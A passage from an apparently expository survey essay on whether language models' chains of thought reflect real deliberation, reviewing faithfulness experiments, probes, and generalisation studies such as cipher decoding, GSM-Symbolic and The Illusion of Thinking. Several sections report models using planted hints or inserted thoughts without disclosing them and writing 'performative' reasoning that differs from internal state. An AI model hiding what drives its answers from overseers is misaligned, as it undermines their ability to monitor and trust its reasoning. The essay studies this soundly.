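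Hamm and Ajanovic's tests of the separate jobs suggest why thinking made such a difference. The model listed every legal move in 1 of 50 positions with thinking off and in at least 48 with it on. A search cannot succeed if the model often leaves out a move the search needs. With thinking on or off, the model correctly judged whether a complete plan was valid in 47 or 48 of 50 cases. This seems much better than GPT-4 in 2023, but they generated the invalid plans at random, and these are probably easier to spot than a model's own nearly correct plans.

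The search used an average of 330,000 tokens per problem with thinking on. Hamm and Ajanovic reduced this to 18,000 by asking the model whether each position was new and dropping those that were not, but the number of problems solved fell from 47 to 42. A poor choice of prompt could bring the success rate close to zero. They had expected that separating the choice of a move from the description of its result would help, but it usually made the results worse.

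They also gave the Blocksworld problems to GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, without any search program, and it solved every one. An outer search could still make up for much of a small model's weakness, but it could not improve on the large model's perfect score on these problems. By then, developers were training models to try alternatives and backtrack within a single chain of thought, so the model itself did part of the work that Yao and colleagues had given to a program.

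## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can write out alternatives, check them, and then give an answer that doesn't depend on any of those steps. This isn't deliberation under the working definition, which requires the outcome of the checks to determine the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports the process that produced the answer.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful in two ways. It may have no effect on the answer, or it may affect the answer but leave out something else that did too, such as a hint in the prompt. Only a chain with no effect counts directly against deliberation in the written steps, but several of the best-known experiments measure omissions.

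### Five tests

Nobody has an independent record of how a large model reached its answer, so researchers usually change something and see what happens. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a question in which 30% of Huhulians own at least one television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to choose the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option. Researchers can test such a chain in five ways.

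- Cut the chain short. A program removes the later sentences and makes the model answer at once. If it still chooses 7.2%, it did not need the missing sentences.
- Insert a mistake. When the chain gave 20% in place of 24%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the altered step.
- Paraphrase the chain. If rewording lowers accuracy, the model may have relied on something in the wording other than its ordinary meaning.
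- Plant a hint. The experimenter suggests an answer in the prompt, then looks at whether the model adopts it and whether the chain mentions it.
- Read the answer early. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's internal values, predicts the final answer before the text states it.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned some of these tests into scores. Let $p_{\text{orig}}$ be the probability that the model gives to its answer after writing its chain, and $p_{\text{nec}}$ the probability of the same answer when the prompt forbids any written thinking. The necessity score is

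$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{nec}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{nec}})}.$$

The score approaches 1 when the answer becomes very unlikely without the chain, and is 0 when the chain makes no difference. Similar scores measure the effect of rewording the chain or replacing it with one from an unrelated task.

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with known faults. One version learned from questions that contained the correct answer, so its written steps could not have produced the answer. The scores distinguished this version from others that wrote their steps in a code or wrote irrelevant text. But the necessity score can be misleading when a model is confident. If the probability of the answer is 0.99 with the chain and 0.90 without it, the chain hardly matters, but the score is 0.83.

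### Results from 2023

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted hints in the worked examples of a prompt. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the hints, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention them. So a fluent explanation could omit something that influenced the answer, at least when researchers set out to mislead the model.

Lanham and colleagues tested ordinary questions instead. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model, trained as a helpful assistant, eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains per question. The chains averaged four sentences. The table shows five of the sets, and its last two columns give roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over different points in the chain.

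| Question set | Correct without chain | Correct with chain | Answer changed when chain cut short | Answer changed by inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

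On AQuA, removing the whole chain changed more than 60% of the answers, but on the school science questions it made almost no difference. The small effect was nearly inevitable, because a model that is right 96% of the time both with and without a chain can change its answer on at most 8% of the questions.

The logic questions show that steps can influence an answer without improving it. The chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy on almost every set, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

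Larger models depended less on their chains. On seven of the eight sets, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, larger models also changed their answers less often, and every model changed them less often on easier sums. The likely reason is that a more capable model can answer more of the questions in a single forward pass.

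*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) notes that the finding about model size came from only one family of models. Its title also suggests that a model may look unfaithful on this measure simply because it is usually right without the written steps. A chain the model did not need may still accurately describe how to solve the problem, but it is poor evidence of deliberation.

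### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models mention the hints that influence them. It reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found that the same model, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints it used 74.8% of the time. The hints in this later test were more explicit, its judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. The two rates differ so much that neither is a stable property of the model. Both studies still found that it often used a hint without mentioning it, and even in *Lie to Me* this happened in about a quarter of cases.

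Reasoning models seem more likely than ordinary ones to mention what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans planted cues such as a professor's opinion or wrong worked examples. Reasoning versions of Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek mentioned the cues more often than seven ordinary models did, though the rate varied a lot from cue to cue. Responses that did not mention a cue were shorter than those that did in 69% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model. Training that rewards short responses could therefore make models less likely to mention what influenced them.

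### The same question asked both ways

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful chains without planting any hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", in which exactly one answer should be yes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. The reasoning in one of these responses was that "south of" meant little for places on different continents.

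Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode, and 0.04% (2 of 4,834 pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long chain of thought. An earlier version of the study, which included more ambiguous questions, reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

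The steps may still have affected the answer in some of these cases. In about half of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the two chains cited different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, but did not switch arguments. The change in wording may have led the model to recall a different date, and the answer may then have followed from that date. The evidence against the steps is clearer in the roughly 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs where it cited the same facts but switched its argument. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that probes could partly detect the lean towards yes or no before the chain began.

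They found a different problem in answers to the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. One question asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its ordinary mode, tried a single example for $n = 2$, which failed, and then wrote that after "careful examination" there were no solutions for any $n$ of 2 or more. The final answer, $n = 1$, was correct, but the written steps did not justify it. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. Unjustified leaps like this were less common in reasoning models than in ordinary models from the same developers.

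### When the model has settled on its answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to track the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 120B as their chains of thought progressed. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal values, cut the chain short and made the model answer, and used a second language model, the monitor, to check whether the text so far had settled on an answer.

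On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. To measure the mismatch, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose through the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where 0 means they rose at the same rate. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so this model's text did not match its internal state even on some of the hard questions.

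On an MMLU question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the model at first favoured an answer correct for Python 2. At step 38 its text pointed out the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in the first case performative and in the second genuine.

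Boppana and colleagues report in their abstract that backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but their detailed results are weaker. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, such moments made up 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% of steps in the other chains. They also found no consistent link between individual written changes of mind and internal ones. A "wait" in the text is therefore only modest evidence that the model is reconsidering.

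Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured commitment sentence by sentence. They cut each chain after sentence $i$, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence $p_i$ in that answer. They then located the sentence with the largest rise in confidence,

$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} (p_i - p_{i-1}),$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences. They used only chains that had helped, leaving out questions that the model could answer correctly without one.

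Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, the jump came 43% to 68% of the way through its chains of thought, depending on the questions, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's.

To see which steps mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME problems by up to 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. So the steps before the jump had a large effect on the answer. In some chains, the models also had high confidence in a different answer before dropping it, and these chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight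 to the final answer. This is fairly good evidence that the models considered alternatives.

Changing half of the numbers after the jump altered the answer in 28% of runs, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in calling these later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without influencing it. The method also locates the jump in hindsight. If a late check had overturned the answer, the jump would normally have come later, and the check would have counted as useful reasoning. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have corrected a wrong one. To find out, an experimenter would have to plant an error before the check and see whether the model corrects it.

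### Training on steps from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, altered the steps that models learned from. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each correct path, the training text contained a record of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

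$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left. A program could check every line of such a record, which is impossible for ordinary prose. In a second version of the training data, each maze came with the record for a different maze.

The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a legal path to the goal. Each model trained on 500,000 examples. The unfamiliar caves are open layouts from a generator that produced none of the training examples.

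| Training mazes | Record before the path | Same kind of maze | Unfamiliar caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Loops allowed | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Loops allowed | From another maze | 89.1 | 95.4 |

A record from another maze contains no information about the maze being solved, so its content cannot explain the rise from 10.0% to 83.3%. The extra tokens may have given the network more positions in which to calculate, as dots did for models trained to use them in Pfau and colleagues' experiments.

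Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct paths, did not make the steps more accurate overall. The model trained on correct records of mazes with loops went from solving 56.2% of mazes to solving 89.1% after reinforcement learning, but the share of its correct paths that had a fully valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results show that a network can benefit from steps without using their meaning, but they are limited evidence about chains of thought in language models. The path is itself a series of moves, each chosen based on the earlier ones, so even a model with an irrelevant record wrote some real steps. Training also favored ignoring these records, because they were always irrelevant. Language models, by contrast, learn from text whose steps usually matter, and inserting mistakes into their chains of thought does change their answers.

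Valmeekam and colleagues argue that valid steps do not reliably accompany correct answers, even after training on correct records. But the model trained on loop-free mazes wrote a fully valid record before 97.7% of its correct paths through such mazes. That is quite close agreement, since a single illegal operation made a record invalid, but the agreement weakened on searches longer than those in training.

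When they swapped only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped records grew. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The dip also suggests that the models used the records when most were correct, and lost accuracy when some were not.

### Whether to call it thinking

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, argues that terms like "thinking" give users false confidence and send researchers in unproductive directions. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the prompt and the steps lead to the solution in any logical way, other than by changing the probabilities of the next token. Their objection is not that the process fails to resemble human thought.

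Training usually rewards correct answers without directly rewarding or penalizing the steps before them. One version of DeepSeek-R1, trained only by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. DeepSeek then added training to make the text more readable for people, so its readability tells us little about how the model uses the chains.

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating the length of a chain as a measure of effort. The maze experiments partly support them. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, the length of the written record had almost no linear relation to the length of the A\* search across all the test mazes (a correlation of 0.008). But on mazes like those in its training, where it had learned what a record should look like, the two lengths ranked the mazes in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98).

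Their contrast between logic and probability is less convincing. A written step can affect a language model's output only by changing the probabilities of later tokens. If the model writes that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and this makes "7.2%" the most probable answer, the step has led to the solution both logically and statistically. A better test is to change the content of the step and see whether the answer changes to match, as it did in the Huhulian example.

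Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a chain can omit a hint and still be faithful. A doctor might diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray after a colleague has suggested it, and mention only the X-ray in her notes. The colleague's remark may have made her look harder at one part of the image, but her reasoning from the image could still have decided the diagnosis. In the same way, a hint might make certain steps more likely, and those steps might then produce the answer. Hint experiments usually cannot rule this out.

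*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives direct evidence that text in a model's chain of thought can strongly affect its answer even when the model doesn't disclose it. The experimenters inserted a thought such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into the chain. DeepSeek-R1 normally gave the targeted answer 99.7% of the time, but only 43.6% of the time after a plausible inserted thought and 26.4% after an extreme one. It disclosed the inserted reasoning in only 35.3% of the plausible cases and 5.1% of the extreme ones.

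Another reply is that steps matter most when the model cannot do the task without them. The 2023 results on algebra and school science fit this, as do the 2026 results on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU. The probe's early lead over the monitor was also smaller when Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The theory of serial computation supports the reply more firmly, because if a list of cup swaps is too long for one forward pass, a model that reliably gets the right answer must have used its intermediate results.

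Scalena and colleagues found that where confidence jumped depended more on the model family than on task difficulty. But they had excluded questions that the models could answer without a chain, where unnecessary steps are most likely.

### Trick questions without written steps

Psychologists have long used trick questions to separate quick answers from considered ones. In one, the lilies on a lake double every day and cover it after 10 days, and people have to work out when they covered half of it. The tempting answer is 5 days, but the correct one is 9. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) gave ten generations of OpenAI models questions designed to prompt such errors. Reese (2023) describes the study in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*.

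GPT-3 solved fewer than 5% of these problems without writing any steps. When the prompt added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", it always wrote steps, and its score rose to about 30%. The share of tempting wrong answers fell from about 80% to 25%. GPT-4 solved nearly 80% with written steps, while fewer than 40% of human participants answered correctly.

The earlier results fit the idea that writing steps moves a model from System 1 to System 2. But ChatGPT still did better than people when the researchers prevented it from writing steps. Kosinski took this as a sign that the models' intuitions may be better than ours. Another possible explanation is that the newer models had seen more such puzzles in training, since the lily problem is well known.

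A correct answer to a trick question does not show that a model deliberated. The lily problem takes one subtraction once the solver sees that the lake was half covered a day before it was full, so it needs little serial computation. People find it hard because they have to resist a tempting wrong answer. A model that is no longer biased toward that answer can give the right one immediately, as some people do through "logical intuitions".

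### Text, internal states and computation

Wenshuo Wang's position paper considers three hypotheses about whether written text, internal states, or serial computation mainly drives reasoning. If the text drives it, changing the meaning of a step should change the answer, and an equal amount of other computation should not have the same effect. If internal states drive it, they should often determine the answer before the model writes it, and changing them should alter the answer even if the text stays the same. If computation drives it, extra sampling or search should produce most of the gain, whatever form the extra computation takes.

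Asking for a chain of thought changes all three at once, so Wang proposes tests that change them one at a time. Each change to the text or the internal states would also need a control that uses the same amount of computation but lacks the relevant content.

Wang then compared methods of all three kinds on three open models. On a corrected version of GSM8K, methods that adjusted internal states did best, by 1.9 percentage points. On questions that required finding and combining several documents, methods using a written plan led by 2.3 points. On competition mathematics, extra sampling and search led by 3.4 points. No approach was consistently best on programming.

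The most direct evidence for the role of internal states comes from the corrected GSM8K. When Wang removed internal states that seemed to carry intermediate results, accuracy fell 8.6 points more than it did after a comparable sham change. Putting the correct states into a failed attempt recovered 6.3 points more than a control did. Removing the states while keeping the text lowered accuracy by 4.9 points more than corrupting the text while keeping the states. On the document questions, corrupting the text did more harm instead, by 1.9 points.

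These are good grounds for thinking that internal states account for much of the reasoning on school mathematics, but weaker grounds for treating them as the default explanation of reasoning, since a different approach performed best on two of the other three sets of questions. Wang calls school mathematics the "ordinary" case and treats the others as special, but someone interested in hard problems could reasonably do the opposite. The document task also included the written plan by design, so the plan's importance there is not surprising.

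The amounts of computation were also small. The winning methods used only about 1.25 to 2.25 times as much as a direct answer, whereas reasoning models may write thousands of tokens. With so little computation, much of the work has to happen inside a few forward passes, which favours internal states over written steps.

Text and internal states are also less separate than Wang's hypotheses imply. Written steps affect the answer through the internal states they produce when the model reads them back, so evidence that those states matter does not rule out a role for the text. When a calculation is too long for one forward pass, the written intermediate results are part of the calculation.

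## Whether the steps carry over to unfamiliar problems

Even when a chain of thought determines a model's answer, it may work only on problems that resemble the training text, as the imitation explanation predicts. Testing this prediction requires two problems that use the same procedure but differ in length, wording or rules. If the prediction is right, the model should be more accurate on the problem that looks more like the training text.

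The rival claim is that the model has learned the procedure but sometimes slips. If it makes a mistake at each step with probability $\varepsilon$ and never recovers, its accuracy on a problem with $n$ steps is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

however unfamiliar the problem looks. Accuracy falls with length on this account too, so failure on longer problems is weak evidence for imitation. Changes that leave the number of steps alone are a better test.

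### Longer multiplications and taller stacks

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiplication, on logic puzzles about the owners of a row of houses, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers. GPT-4 multiplied two 3-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. On all three tasks, scores fell towards zero as the problems got larger.

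They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of limited size. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. It still failed on these when trained on written steps as well as answers, and when trained far past the point where scores level off, a method that sometimes leads a network to a general solution.

To find out what the model had learned, Dziri and colleagues broke each calculation into steps. For 7 × 49, the solver first works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then adds the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, which gives 343. They counted how often the operations leading to each intermediate number had appeared together in the training data. These combinations were much more common when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. This supports imitation, although it is only a correlation. When the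 model multiplied 4-digit numbers by 2-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of its correct answers came after working that contained a mistake.

Dziri and colleagues also argued from probability that long problems will defeat any model that writes one token after another. Let $s_n$ be the chance that the working is correct after $n$ steps, and let $c$ be the largest chance of getting back to the correct working after a mistake. Then

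$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}),$$

and on very long problems accuracy cannot exceed $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. They took $c$ to be much smaller than $\varepsilon$, because a model would recover only by luck, and this puts the ceiling near zero. But a model that checks its work does not depend on luck. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.09, the ceiling is 90%. The argument is therefore much weaker against models that can find their own mistakes.

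In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) taught models a method through worked examples instead of training. In each problem, all the blocks start on a table, and the model must stack them in a given order. It only needs to find the bottom block in the goal and add the others in turn. The worked examples used two or three blocks, and the test problems used 3 to 20. The results table gives the percentage of 261 problems that each model solved.

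| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Examples that justify each move, for any planning problem | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Examples of a method for any block problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Examples of stacking from the table | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 59.3%, but it dropped sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, whereas a person who understands how to stack three blocks can stack ten. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns, and that only examples written for a very narrow class of problem gave a large gain. Their table does not support the second conclusion, because the more general method, which takes every stack apart and rebuilds it, did nearly as well as the narrow one for two of the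 models and better for Claude 3 Opus.

On coin flips, by contrast, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on lists of up to four steps, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 steps. A model that follows the procedure but makes an error about once in 300 steps would show a similar decline. Changing the rule of a task lowered accuracy more. The model was right 51% of the time when it had to join the last letters of several words, but only 27% of the time with their last vowels. Finding the last vowel is slightly harder, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

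Another task was to simplify expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), where 5 + 1 = 6, 9 − 6 = 3 and 3/3 = 1. Only 118 calculations with two single-digit numbers were possible, and GPT-4-Turbo got all of them right but still failed on long expressions. Stechly and colleagues inferred that the model failed because it had not learned the procedure, rather than because errors accumulated. However, the model also has to find the innermost bracket and copy the rest of the expression correctly, and the 118 calculations test neither skill. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) found errors of this kind in Blocksworld, where models lost track of where the blocks were.

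### Common and rare ciphers

Shift ciphers are close to an ideal test, because the same procedure has both common and rare versions. A shift cipher moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. To decode FDW with a shift of 3, you move each letter back three places, so F becomes C, D becomes A and W becomes T, which gives CAT. If the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, a coded letter $x$ with shift $k$ decodes to

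$$(x - k) \bmod 26,$$

where "mod 26" means that counting back past A continues from Z. In this notation, 5, 3, 22 becomes 2, 0, 19. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, while most other shifts are rare.

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter strings written in each of the 25 shift ciphers. Some decoded to ordinary words such as "mariner" and others to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 solved none of the strings at most shifts when it answered directly, but solved 32% on average when it decoded one letter per line. It was nearly perfect on the same task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

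GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25. A shift of 25 can be undone by going forward one place instead of back 25, so a shift of $k$ requires counting only $\min(k, 26-k)$ places per letter. A procedure with random slips would produce this pattern. GPT-4 also sometimes counted the right number of places in the wrong direction, which suggests that it was counting. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most counting and is the most common shift on the web, and this is a sign of memory.

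GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was a probable string. The table uses Prabhakar and colleagues' counts for two of the ciphers, with 100 strings per row.

| Shift | Correct answer | Written letters all correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Word | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21 | 8 |
| 13 | Word | 16 | 70 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 16 | 26 |

Familiarity seems to have affected the final answers much more than the steps. GPT-4 wrote the correct letters about as often for nonsense as for words, and it did so less often with the common shift of 13 than with the rare shift of 4. The difference appeared when it combined the letters into a final answer. A model that has written S, T, A, Z may answer STAY, because STAY is a word. GPT-4 got many words right in this way despite mistakes in the steps. With a shift of 4, however, it gave a wrong final answer for 14 of the 21 nonsense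 strings whose letters it had decoded correctly. The counts are small and cover only two shifts, but they suggest that GPT-4 followed a real, error-prone procedure in the steps and relied on imitation in the final answer.

### Small models trained from scratch

Outsiders do not know exactly what text the largest models trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch to transform strings of letters using two operations. A rotation shifts every letter 13 places, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and a move puts the first letter at the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before its answer.

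The models solved every problem of the kinds in their training data. In the most informative test, they had trained on two rotations, a rotation followed by a move, and a move followed by a rotation, and then had to do two moves. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time but gave the right final answer in only 0.01% of cases. Starting from ABCD, two moves give BCDA and then CDAB. But in training, a first move was always followed by a rotation, which would turn BCDA into OPQN. Zhao and colleagues report that the models fell back on the most similar combination they had seen.

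Models trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the reverse order made the opposite error. They always produced the wrong steps but reached the right answer, because the order does not affect the result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

The result for two moves is good evidence that these models had learned to continue familiar sequences. Some of the other failures are much weaker evidence. In one test, the model was trained only on double rotations and then had to do two moves. Nothing in its training showed what a move was, so no learner could have succeeded.

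Three combinations also give a model very little evidence that the second instruction is independent of the first. A language model trained on much of the web has far more. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the fine-tuning data were just as narrow. In most cases, adding about 1.5 examples of the new kind for every 10,000 in the training data fixed the failure. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models need to see similar patterns, but it could equally mean that the models had already learned most of what the new task required.

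Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{train}}$ be the model's average error on its $n$ training examples, $R_{\text{test}}$ its expected error on new problems, and $B$ the largest possible error. Let $\Delta$ measure how different the two sets of problems are, from 0 to 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

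This is an upper limit, so it guarantees good performance close to the training data but does not predict bad performance further away. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least $B$, so the theorem rules nothing out.

### School problems with new details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an extra statement that does not affect the answer.

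In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One added condition lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. A second condition takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces the cost further to $18.

In one problem with an irrelevant statement, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, for five of the 25 models.

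| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems barely lowered GPT-4o's score, but it lowered the small open models' scores by several points, perhaps because some of the original problems were in their training data. The effect is uncertain because each original score comes from only 100 problems. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued for a different statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under that test's assumptions.

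The added conditions make a problem longer and harder, so even a model that follows a procedure but sometimes slips would lose accuracy. The drops caused by the irrelevant statement are better evidence of imitation, because the statement leaves the necessary steps unchanged. They were also the largest drops. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question that lacked the statement usually did not help. School textbooks rarely include a number that the solver should ignore, and the models seem to have learned to use every number. A pupil might have learned the same habit, but Mirzadeh and colleagues reported no scores for pupils.

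GSM-Symbolic concluded that current language models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning, but its results table suggests large differences between models. Adding an irrelevant statement lowered accuracy by about 63 points for Phi-3-mini and about 15 for o1-preview, compared with problems that had only new names and numbers. o1-preview also did as well on problems with two extra conditions as on problems without them.

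### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Four of the same researchers, all at Apple, also worked on *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a larger test of reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves $n$ disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
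- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap places along a line by sliding or jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World is the block-stacking task with any starting arrangement.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds scored about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long chain of thought solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) almost every time but began to fail at eight disks (255 moves). As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models started writing shorter chains of thought. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping when the prompt included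 a method for solving the puzzle.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the tests did not distinguish "reasoning from typing". It objected that some solutions were too long for the models to write out, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty.

The objection about output length is right for the largest puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. Even 12 disks would be too many if a model wrote the full list of moves once while thinking, as the prompt required, and again in its answer. Shojaee and colleagues later removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the models had not run out of space when they made their first mistake, typically around move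 40.

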